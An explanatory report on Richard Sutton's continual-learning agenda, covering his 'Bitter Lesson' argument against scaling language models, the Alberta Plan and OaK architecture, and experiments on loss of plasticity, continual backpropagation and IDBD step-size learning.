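# Richard Sutton's continual-learning programme as a route to general AI

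## What does Sutton propose, and does "The Bitter Lesson" support it or support scaling language models?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He thinks general AI will come from agents that keep learning this way for as long as they run, and that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a dead end. Yet many LLM developers cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to keep making the models bigger.

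### Learning from reward and learning from text

Sutton studied psychology at Stanford and in 1978 began working with Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts, where Barto supervised his doctorate. From the early 1980s they developed a general mathematical framework for learning from reward. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), is still the standard reference, according to ACM (2025), the computing society that gave them the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton moved to Alberta in 2003 and also worked for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind from 2017 to 2023.

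A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It isn't shown the correct action, so it has to find good actions by trying them. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the correct output, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match. A program can learn the board game Go either by copying experts' moves from recorded games or by playing and adjusting itself according to who won.

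Reward often comes late. A chess player finds out only at the end whether she has won, perhaps thirty moves after the decisive one. Temporal-difference learning, which ACM calls Barto and Sutton's foremost contribution, deals with this delay. The agent keeps a value function, a learned prediction of the total future reward from a given state, and corrects each prediction by means of the next one. In its simplest form the error at each step is

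δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the predicted value of the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received on the way, and V(s′) is the predicted value of the state it has reached. The agent then moves V(s) by a fraction of δ, and that fraction is the step size.

Sutton used chess to explain the method in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose an agent puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece, and now puts the chance at 65%. The game is still going, so no reward has arrived, but the 15-point rise immediately reinforces the capture, making the agent more likely to play the same move in the same position. With a step size of 0.1, the agent also raises its estimate for the earlier position to 51.5%. Sutton thinks the same process sustains a person through ten years of building a company, as each sign of progress reinforces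 the steps that led to it.

An LLM, by contrast, gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or part of a word in an enormous body of this text, and training adjusts the weights to make whatever came next more probable. Developers then train the network further, and they too use reinforcement learning. For ChatGPT they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's judgements of the answers, and developers also reward more recent models for solving problems in mathematics and programming. The learning normally stops when the model goes into service.

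From then on the weights stay fixed. A user can change the model's answers by putting new facts into its context, the text it works from during a conversation, but this doesn't change the weights. There are exceptions. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data pooled from many users.

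Sutton wants an agent with no division between training and use. It would learn at every moment from its own stream of observations, actions and rewards, which he calls experience. His main reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so nobody can teach the agent everything in advance, and it will have to learn about the situations it meets as it meets them.

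He has developed the programme over seven years:

- March 2019: Sutton publishes "The Bitter Lesson" on his website.
- 2022: Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, set out twelve steps towards an agent that learns continually.
- February 2023: Sutton parts ways with DeepMind, which is closing its Edmonton laboratory. He tells Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind*, that he does not see language models as "the most fruitful way to make fundamental progress".
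- 2025: He writes "Welcome to the Era of Experience" with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and gives talks on OaK (options and knowledge), a design for the agent. Patel's interview appears in September.
- May 2026: He lectures on OaK at MIT, an event that the student newspaper covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).
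- July 2026: He leaves the start-up Keen Technologies and founds Oak Lab with Javed, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

### The argument of the essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more and more computation have ended up far ahead of methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the problem. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. A researcher on a project of ordinary length treats the available computation as fixed, so adding her own knowledge is nearly the only way to improve her results. But far more computation becomes available slightly later, and by then the knowledge she added has made her system too complicated to take advantage of it.

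He gives four cases. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, large-scale search and a value function learned through self-play made decades of work on human Go knowledge irrelevant. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation; deep learning later went further in that direction. Vision researchers once programmed their systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes. The neural networks that replaced those systems build in little beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point of an image.

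Sutton draws two general points from this history. The first is that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale with computation without limit. The second is that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and build in only the methods that let an agent find such things for itself. He closes by asking for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

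The chess example supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, and the programs after it judged positions by features that grandmasters had crafted by hand, and guided their search with many chess-specific techniques. Deep Blue's win is good evidence that search benefited from extra computation, but little evidence that human knowledge had become dispensable by then.

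### Two readings

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among LLM researchers. They ask whether any new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning whether it will improve automatically as computation grows. They assume that LLMs meet this test, since performance has risen steadily with the computation used in training.

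People who cite "The Bitter Lesson" in support of scaling language models have good grounds in the text. Sutton lists "learning on huge training sets" among the reasons for deep learning's success in speech recognition, and those sets were recordings with transcripts that people had made. He also counts computer vision as a success. He doesn't mention data there, but the networks learned from millions of images that people had labelled. The knowledge he warns against throughout is the kind that researchers write into a program, such as phonemes or edge detectors, and researchers don't write grammar into an LLM.

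Sutton bases his own reading on the essay's last lines. An LLM contains an enormous amount of what people have discovered, because people wrote it down. He seems to have read the essay this way before LLMs overshadowed his field. In the Alberta Plan, drafted in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and three years before his interview with Patel, Sutton and his co-authors invoke the bitter lesson by name and say that methods based on "human insight into the problem domain and human-labeled training sets" fail to scale. Web text has no labels in the strict sense, so the phrase doesn't quite cover pretraining, but they also contrast ordinary experience with "special training sets" of any kind.

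When Patel asked whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson, Sutton gave a mixed answer. He said they are clearly a way of using massive computation and will scale "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. If they do, LLMs will become another example of a more general method overtaking a knowledge-based one. He treats this as a forecast. In the same interview, he called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. The Tech reported that at MIT in 2026 he said "we just have to see" whether another approach will supersede LLMs.

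Karpathy, on the other side, accepts part of the criticism. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports his view that today's LLMs lack a single clean algorithm that one could simply set running in the world, and that the field may be exploiting existing methods at the expense of exploring new ones.

### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week in *A Better Lesson*, and one of his arguments bears directly on LLMs. He observed that image-recognition networks succeed partly because people designed convolution to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. These networks also lack features of human vision such as colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light, which is why a few pieces of tape could make one network mistake a stop sign for a 45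 mph speed limit sign. If the remedy is a bigger training set, people must assemble it and encode in the labels what the system should learn. Brooks called that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming colour constancy directly.

Brooks meant this as a refutation. He argued that human ingenuity is still needed and only moves to the data, the network design or the special-purpose chips, so a fair comparison has to count all of that human work along with the money and electricity. But his point about labels is close to the one Sutton now makes against LLMs. Brooks concludes from it that AI will always need large amounts of human design, whereas Sutton wants methods that need as little as possible.

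Some of Brooks's reply does not address what Sutton argued. Sutton mentions convolution himself, so he was not asking for networks with nothing built in. Brooks also cited computer architects who said that the doubling time for computation on a single chip had stretched from one year to twenty, but Sutton's argument rests on the cost of computation in general. Brooks's point about energy has held up better. He contrasted the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car needs for its computers with the 20 watts of a human brain, and Oak Lab has now set 20 watts as the target for its own agent.

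In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton prefers systems that learn to systems that carry their designers' theories of the task, and LLMs meet that criterion. His case against them also needs the premises that text written by people is the harmful kind of human knowledge, and that learning from it will level off while learning from experience will not. He argues for neither premise in the essay. The words "experience" and "reinforcement" do not occur in it, and he says nothing there about learning after deployment, so it gives his continual-learning programme only general support.

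### Does starting from human knowledge always turn out badly?

In the interview, Patel pressed Sutton on a compromise, which was to begin with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing in principle makes such a start bad, but in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and truly scalable methods then beat them. In his follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which he described as a necessary intermediate stage.

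Go offers the best test, because DeepMind built programs that learned with and without human games. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. A successor of similar design beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and the rules of the game. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

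| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) | No | 5,185 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The win can't be credited entirely to learning without human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes in the network's design were worth about 600 Elo points each. For a cleaner comparison, they trained a network of the new design only to predict experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

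But that network only copied, whereas Patel proposes copying first and then learning from experience. AlphaGo Master is the closest comparison. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but added human games and hand-made features, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Because it added both, the match doesn't show which one made it weaker.

So Go programs that used human knowledge did end up weaker than those that didn't, as Sutton's rule predicts, but "bad" is too strong a word for that knowledge. Programs that started from human games were the first to beat a world champion, and Master won 60 out of 60 games against leading professionals. The researchers also didn't stay committed to using human data, since they published a program without it nineteen months after the match with Lee Sedol.

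Two months later, AlphaZero extended the result to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It received only the rules, and a separate copy learned each game by self-play. In chess, it passed Stockfish, a champion program full of handcrafted knowledge, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It then lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaZero's designers removed this knowledge, and it still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out, and leaving this one out did no visible damage, although the two programs also differed in other ways. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero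 as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong.

In the published method, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero's value function on the final result of each game. This contradicts Sutton's claim to Patel that AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, used temporal-difference learning instead of waiting for final outcomes. AlphaZero is therefore evidence for learning from self-play in general, but not for Sutton's temporal-difference technique.

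The larger difficulty is that this may not apply beyond board games. Karpathy is sceptical of AlphaZero as an argument against LLMs because, in TBPN Digest's summary, Go is a closed game with fixed rules. A program that has the rules can simulate the game perfectly, and AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in forty days, each with an undisputed result. An agent that deals with customers or repairs machinery has no such simulator, and its early mistakes can do harm, so a head start from human knowledge could help it much more than it helped a Go program. Sutton accepts at least that games differ in this way. In the Sequoia Capital episode he said that in games and formal mathematics the program already has a model of what each move will do, and that the field cannot yet build systems that learn such a model of the world and then plan with it.

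He was also milder there about human knowledge than he had been with Patel. He said AlphaZero's success "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help and there is nothing wrong with it. Javed went further and said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning once people were using it.

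## How would the agent in the Alberta Plan and the OaK architecture work?

An agent that keeps learning while people use it has to act, learn and plan at the same time. The Alberta Plan describes a basic agent that could do this and a twelve-step roadmap for building it. OaK, the eleventh step, adds a way for the agent to invent its own concepts and skills. Sutton wants the starting design to be small. At MIT in May 2026, he said the core architecture might take "something like five pages of code", according to The Tech.

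### Four commitments

The agent in the Alberta Plan learns from ordinary experience, without prepared training sets, human help or access to the inner workings of its environment. Its observations leave out much of what matters (a robot can't see round a corner, for example), so it has to build its own summary of the situation.

The Alberta Plan also commits to temporal uniformity, meaning that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike. If the agent learns, plans, or invents new features and subtasks, it does so at every time step. It may learn more slowly about parts of the world that seem stable, provided it can speed up again when they start to change. The paper describes this rule as partly a self-imposed discipline, because it leaves fewer designs to choose from, and acknowledges that some situations may justify breaking it.

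Computing power is always limited, however fast it grows, and this affects even single decisions. A robot that has to react within a tenth of a second may not have time to work out the best action. It may do better to act immediately on a decent guess, or to take a harmless action while it works out a better one.

The last commitment concerns environments that contain other agents, including people. They may cooperate or compete with the agent and may change their behaviour in response to its actions. Sutton and his co-authors are particularly interested in agents that extend someone else's abilities, such as prostheses and cognitive assistants.

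### Why the agent can't finish learning

Javed and Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, their reason for having an agent keep learning while in use, in a 2024 paper. Javed had already presented it at a seminar of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Amii's announcement, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), states that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best policy and value function even with infinite data. The agent therefore has to approximate, and Sutton argues in the Sequoia Capital episode that the approximation should suit the part of the world the agent is in now.

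Suppose a delivery robot can store only one number for how long lifts take. It works for six months in a building where they take 20 seconds, then for six months in one where they take 60. The best fixed number is 40, which is wrong by 20 seconds all year. A robot that keeps adjusting its number is about right in both buildings, except just after the move. Neither building has changed, so the robot gains from continual learning even in a world that stays the same.

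*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in formal studies. When researchers limit an agent relative to its environment, the agent makes the best use of its capacity by continually adapting rather than settling on a fixed solution. Lewandowski and colleagues add that such limits can be ad hoc.

The argument also depends on the agent staying in one part of the world for a while. If the robot switched buildings at random before every trip, it could do no better than 40, and adjusting the number wouldn't help. Bigger computers don't remove the problem. Javed points out in the Sequoia Capital episode that two equally complex systems can't fully model each other, so any world with several large agents will be too big for any of them to model fully.

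### One time step

The base agent has four parts: perception, policies, value functions and a transition model. Suppose the agent is the delivery robot, halfway down a corridor, and it receives a new camera image and a reward. Perception combines the image with the previous state and the last action to produce a new state, which might include features such as "near a door" or "battery low". The main policy turns that state into the next action. A minimal agent would need only perception and this policy.

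The value functions meanwhile evaluate the new state, and the agent adjusts its policies and value functions by temporal-difference learning. It also corrects the transition model by comparing the predicted state and reward with those that followed. Because the model predicts states, the robot doesn't have to predict every pixel of the next image.

All of this happens at every time step, in what Sutton and colleagues call the foreground. Planning runs in the background whenever it doesn't interfere with the foreground. The agent starts from a state, which may not be its current one, and uses the transition model to predict what would follow from an action. It then judges the outcome with its value functions and adjusts its policies and value functions accordingly. A time step may leave room for only a few of these calculations, so a plan usually takes many steps to complete. Sutton and colleagues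 compare this division to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

Planning is useful when part of the world changes and the rest doesn't. If a corridor closes, the robot can work out the consequences for many routes without walking them all again.

The agent can also have policies that pursue something other than the main reward, each with its own value function, and OaK's subtasks depend on them. Such a value function can predict the future total of any signal, such as how much charge the robot will use before it reaches the next door.

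### The roadmap

Sutton and colleagues try to meet each difficulty first in the simplest setting in which it arises. They therefore start with supervised learning, which is surprising in a programme based on experience. The learner receives an endless stream of inputs with correct outputs, and the relation between them slowly drifts. At first the researchers supply the features, and the learner has to track the drift while learning which features are relevant. Then it has to make new features by combining old ones, and because it can keep only a limited number, it must decide which to discard. In the Sequoia Capital episode, Sutton called this second problem, continual deep learning, almost the most important of the twelve, because an agent that solved it could keep its model of the world up to date.

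The next group of steps covers prediction and control, in which the agent learns from its own stream of signals and chooses actions. Researchers usually divide reinforcement learning into episodes, such as games with a beginning and an end. This agent runs without end, so it aims for the highest average reward per time step. The planning steps keep this aim and include a search for good ways to choose which states to plan about.

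The remaining steps in the roadmap are complete prototypes. The first plans only with single actions, and the Alberta Plan describes it as likely to be "weak and limited in many ways". The second adds options, and OaK then adds a process that replaces whatever proves useless. A final prototype would increase the abilities of a person or another agent. The Alberta Plan, written in 2022, was meant to cover the next five to ten years, and it describes the last steps as less concrete than the others.

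### The OaK cycle

The options in OaK's name are ways of behaving, such as "walk to the lift", each with a rule for when to stop. The knowledge is what the agent believes its options will lead to. In the abstract of his August 2025 talk, Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, Sutton divides the work into five stages, all of which would run continually.

The agent begins by building a new feature from those it already has. The delivery robot might combine "metal contacts ahead" with "current flowing into the battery" to get a feature that is high when it is at a charger.

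If the feature ranks highly enough, the agent sets itself the subtask of attaining it. At MIT, Sutton illustrated this stage with a video of a baby going from toy to toy, who seemed to be setting herself problems such as making a sound happen again. He thinks an agent must set such problems for itself, because its designers can't list them all in advance.

The agent then learns an option that solves the subtask, and it doesn't have to set aside time for practice. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns about several options from the same stream of experience while behaving in some other way. For each option, it gives more weight to the actions that option would have been likely to choose.

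The agent next learns a model of the option, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect along the way and what state it will be in when the option stops. The agent can then plan with the option as it plans with a single action, skipping the steps in between.

Sutton uses the word "model" for this kind of knowledge. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, a Chinese news article (胡, 2026), reports that he told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that a model should answer questions such as whether he would be happy if he took a certain job. He said the industry has an extremely narrow idea of a world model, as a low-level physics simulator. An agent could in principle become able to answer questions like the one about the job by repeating the cycle, because it can build new features from old ones and then learn options for attaining them.

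### What the agent keeps

The agent would soon run out of room if it kept everything it made, so OaK continually scores its features, subtasks, options and models by how useful they are. Sutton, Machado and colleagues define an option as useful if, in at least one state, the planner rates it above every alternative, based on the option's model. If a model never helps in planning, the agent eventually deletes it along with its option and subtask, and uses the space for a feature that has not yet had a subtask. The agent also raises or lowers each feature's rank according to how much it helps learning and planning.

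The difficulty is judging which features and options will be useful later. An option for leaving a burning building might go unused for years, and a feature with no value of its own might be needed to build a valuable one. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues ask how the agent could take likely future usefulness into account, but they don't offer a method.

They also propose an "option keyboard", which would let the agent combine options without storing every combination. Each key corresponds to a subtask, and the agent can press several at once, as in a chord. The robot might press "reach the charger" together with "stay near the wall". Depending on the design, it then either blends two options it has learned separately or treats the chord as a new subtask and learns an option for that.

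### A subtask that respects the reward

A subtask can easily teach the agent something harmful. Suppose the robot sets itself the task of reaching the charger, each step costs 1, and there is a short route across a hazard that costs 8 more. If the subtask rewards only speed, the robot will learn to cross the hazard. In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent keeps counting the original rewards and costs, and receives a bonus for stopping where the chosen feature is high. With a bonus of 10, the routes compare as follows:

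| Route to the charger | Cost of steps | Cost of hazard | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 4 steps | −4 | 0 | +10 | 6 |
| Across the hazard, 2 steps | −2 | −8 | +10 | 0 |

The agent therefore learns the safe route.

The size of the bonus comes from the agent's own value function. Sutton, Machado and colleagues calculate the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, so a feature's weight w measures how much it currently adds. The bonus for stopping in a state where the feature has the value x is

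(w̄ − w) · x

where w̄ is one of the highest values that the weight takes over time. The agent adds this bonus to the ordinary value of the state where it stops. If being at the charger currently adds nothing (w = 0), has at times added 10 (w̄ = 10), and x is 1 at the charger, the bonus is 10. Without it the agent would have no reason to learn the route now. With it, the agent prepares for the times when the charger matters.

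Suppose the robot's rounds get longer and the charger is worth 10 again. The option's model predicts a penalty of 4 followed by arrival at the charger, so the planner can value the starting point at 10 − 4 = 6 in one calculation. If it had only single actions, it would have to work backwards from the charger, valuing the cells on the route at 9, 8, 7 and 6.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Sutton, Machado and colleagues first tested the idea in a small simulated grid of two rooms joined by a gap. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the second room and lost 1 for each step through a penalty zone in the first. Each step of delay reduced the value of future rewards by 1%. The agent moved at random for 50,000 steps and learned models of its four basic moves and of an option for reaching the gap.

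The agent planned much faster with a reward-respecting option than with the basic moves alone. When the researchers gave it an option that took the shortest path to the gap, it planned more slowly than with no option at all. They suggest this was because each extra option adds a calculation for every state the planner considers, and because this one led through the penalty zone, so it was rarely part of a good plan.

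The bonus has to be in proportion to the rewards. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent learned to walk round the penalty zone, but with a weight of 100 it took the shortest path through it. At a weight of 100, the 1% discount takes about 1 point off the bonus for each step of delay, which is as much as the penalty for a step through the zone. A weight of 10 led to an intermediate route, and planning with that route was still faster than planning with the shortest path.

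The second test used four rooms, in which a move went in the intended direction only two times in three. The researchers compared four ways of producing options. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and then "eigenoptions", which the agent derives from the layout of its environment without regard to reward. Planning was slowest with options from a method called option-critic, which uses the main reward but sets no subtasks. Option-critic was at a disadvantage in this test because it learns accurately only about states it often visits, whereas the planner picked states at random.

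The advantage was in speed. Given enough time, planning with basic moves alone reached a slightly higher estimated value than any other method, though the authors say the difference may not be significant.

These results support the middle of the OaK cycle, from subtask to planning, but only in small gridworlds. They don't test the beginning or end of the cycle. The researchers gave the agent a separate feature for each cell and chose the gaps between rooms as its goals, so the agent neither constructed features nor chose among them. It also never replaced an option that turned out to be useless. The researchers ran the stages one after another, although OaK requires them to run together. The paper describes subtasks for attaining features as "both the most novel and the most unproved" of its ideas.

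### What Sutton says is missing

The Alberta Plan calls perception "perhaps the least well understood" part of the base agent. Researchers can design it by hand for a particular problem, for example by having a program remember the last four frames of an Atari game. They don't know how an agent should learn to summarise its past in the way that best serves its policies, value functions and model.

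Sutton and colleagues also leave open how the agent should make new features, when it should discard an old one and how it should choose which to discard. Everything later in the OaK cycle depends on the answers, since poor features lead to poor subtasks and options. But the agent needs working models and planning to find out which features are good, so it will be hard to perfect the parts one at a time. Sutton and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and propose to work on the parts and the whole in parallel, accepting that some effort will be wasted.

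Planning works well in some simple cases, but Sutton and his colleagues don't yet know how to make it work in general, with approximate knowledge, options and chance events. In the paper on subtasks, Sutton, Machado and colleagues describe methods for directing the planner's attention to the right states as "yet to be invented". The Alberta Plan describes learning the transition model as clear in concept but difficult and little explored. When Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. He said that others do learn to predict the next second or millisecond.

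Sutton says he can't show OaK working at a large scale mainly because it needs networks that learn continually and reliably, and "we don't have it yet", as he put it at MIT. When he and Javed launched their company in July 2026, he called today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. A few days later in Shanghai, he acknowledged that OaK can't be built yet and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, 胡 reported.

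## Which parts of the programme have been built and tested?

Researchers have tested several of the learning methods that OaK would need, but nobody has yet combined them into a complete agent. Most of this work deals with three problems in networks that never stop learning: the networks gradually lose the ability to learn, each correction changes weights that were already right, and they learn unreliably from experience they process only once. Sutton and his current or former Alberta colleagues ran most of the experiments described here.

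### Networks that stop learning

After long training, a network can become bad at learning anything new. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier knowledge. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) treats the two as separate obstacles to continual learning.

Some early evidence came from reinforcement learning, where researchers found a "primacy bias", in which what an agent learned first could harm its later learning. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Sutton's group demonstrated the loss of ability to learn directly. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of tasks and trained a network on each in turn to tell two kinds of object apart. The network classified 89% of test images correctly on an early task but only 77%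 on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear network.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published an expanded version in *Nature* in 2024. One of its tests used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. An 18-layer network started with five classes, and the researchers added five more at a time. For comparison, they trained a new network from scratch at every stage. The network that kept learning did better than the new ones at first, but it fell behind after about 40 classes. With all 100, its accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower.

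Another test used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the friction between its feet and the ground. The robot learned to walk well at first but did much worse after repeated changes.

The group's remedy is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, works out how much each weight contributed to an error. The weights start out random, and this initial variety gives training many different features to build on, but ordinary training never renews it. Continual backpropagation does so by replacing a few units that contribute little:

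1. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit inside the network, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. At a slow, fixed rate, it picks the units with the lowest scores, leaving out any that are too new to judge.
3. It gives each of these units new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit has no effect on the output until training finds a use for it.

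If the algorithm replaces one unit in 10,000 at each step, a layer of 1,000 units gets a new one every ten steps. Sutton calls the process "generate and test", with ordinary backpropagation as the test.

Continual backpropagation prevented the decline in the ImageNet tasks, and combining it with a mild penalty on large weights made the walking robot do much better. But a simpler remedy, penalising large weights without continual backpropagation, also reduced the decline in the ImageNet tasks considerably, especially when the researchers added small random changes to the weights.

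Later work has looked for the cause of plasticity loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* reports that deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, don't lose plasticity. But they can't represent most of what a useful agent has to know, so the paper looks for a compromise between linear and ordinary networks. Researchers haven't settled on one explanation. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers on units that have gone dormant and others on changes in the curvature of the error, which is how its slope changes as the weights move.

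### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

In the Sequoia Capital episode, Javed said that updating a whole model on one new example damages what the model already knew. Sutton replied that this forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. In his cure, the network learns a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The network also keeps generating and testing new units, as in continual backpropagation.

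The plasticity experiments don't test whether a network remembers what it learned earlier. In the ImageNet sequence, the researchers measured how well the network learned each new pair of classes but didn't check whether it still recognised the earlier ones, so a network could score perfectly and still forget every previous pair. In the CIFAR-100 test, they kept training the network on the old classes along with the new ones, so it had little chance to forget them.

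Continual backpropagation might cause some forgetting. It replaces units that have contributed little recently, and one of them might hold knowledge the agent needs only once a year. The programme relies mainly on learned step sizes to protect old knowledge.

Another reason to treat "curable" as a prediction is that Sutton said he hopes to put the two parts together "in the next couple years". Javed added that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch rather than apply the cure to an existing one, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else.

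### Deciding which weights should learn

In the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, his talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Sutton calls for a separate learned step size for every weight. The idea goes back to IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), an algorithm he published in 1992.

Suppose a program predicts a number from two inputs, one useful and the other noise. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2, so the error is 2. Each weight then changes by its step size times the error times its input. If both step sizes are 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and the noise gets as much credit as the useful input. If the step size is 0.19 for the useful input and 0.01 for the noise, the weights rise by 0.38 and 0.02. The prediction rises by 0.4 either way, but now the useful input gets nearly all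 the credit.

IDBD has to discover such step sizes from the data. For each input, it does four calculations at every step:

1. β ← β + θ·δ·x·h
2. α = exp(β)
3. w ← w + α·δ·x
4. h ← h·max(0, 1 − α·x²) + α·δ·x

Here x is the input, w is its weight, and δ is the error, the correct answer minus the prediction. The algorithm adjusts β, the natural logarithm of the step size α, instead of α itself so that the step size stays positive. The quantity h is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. The meta-step size θ sets how fast the step sizes change. All the symbols except δ and θ have a separate value for each input.

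The product in the first line is positive when the new correction points the same way as the recent ones. If a weight keeps moving in one direction, its steps have been too small, so α grows. If the corrections keep reversing, α shrinks.

In the example, h is 0.2 for both inputs after the first step. Suppose the useful input is 1 again, the noise is −1, and the correct answer is still 2. The prediction is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the error is 2 again. With θ = 0.1, β rises by 0.04 for the useful input and falls by 0.04 for the noise, and the step sizes become about 0.104 and 0.096. The useful weight then rises to 0.41, while the noise weight falls back almost to zero. These small differences add up over thousands of steps.

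Adam and RMSProp, two standard training methods, also give each weight its own step size. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, explains why this isn't enough. Both methods divide each correction by the typical size of recent corrections to the same weight. This keeps the corrections to a similar scale, but doesn't test whether a different step size would have reduced the error.

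Degris and colleagues tested this on a problem with 20 inputs. Fifteen were irrelevant, so their correct weights were always 0. The other five had correct weights of +1 or −1, and one of these changed sign every 20 examples. The best strategy is to ignore the fifteen irrelevant inputs and quickly adjust the weights of the other five. Over 200,000 steps, IDBD did about as well as a method that the researchers had set to ignore the irrelevant inputs. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than the simplest method, which uses one step size for every weight. They normalise the corrections, which gave all 20 weights the same step size because the inputs varied by the same amount and shared the same error.

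In a second test, the learner had to follow one randomly drifting number from noisy readings. The faster the number drifts, the larger the step size should be, so that the latest reading counts for more. If the typical drift per step equals the typical noise, the best step size is about 0.62, and if the drift is three times the noise, it is about 0.91. Faster drift produced larger errors, and RMSProp responded by reducing the step size when it should have increased it. IDBD kept the step size close to the best value.

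These tests used only linear predictors with at most 20 weights, and IDBD had a serious weakness even there. Making the correct weights ten times larger or smaller shifted the best value of θ by five orders of magnitude, but didn't change the best step size for the simplest method. Choosing θ for a new problem could therefore be very difficult. In 2024, Degris and colleagues called practical step-size optimisation in deep networks "still an open research question".

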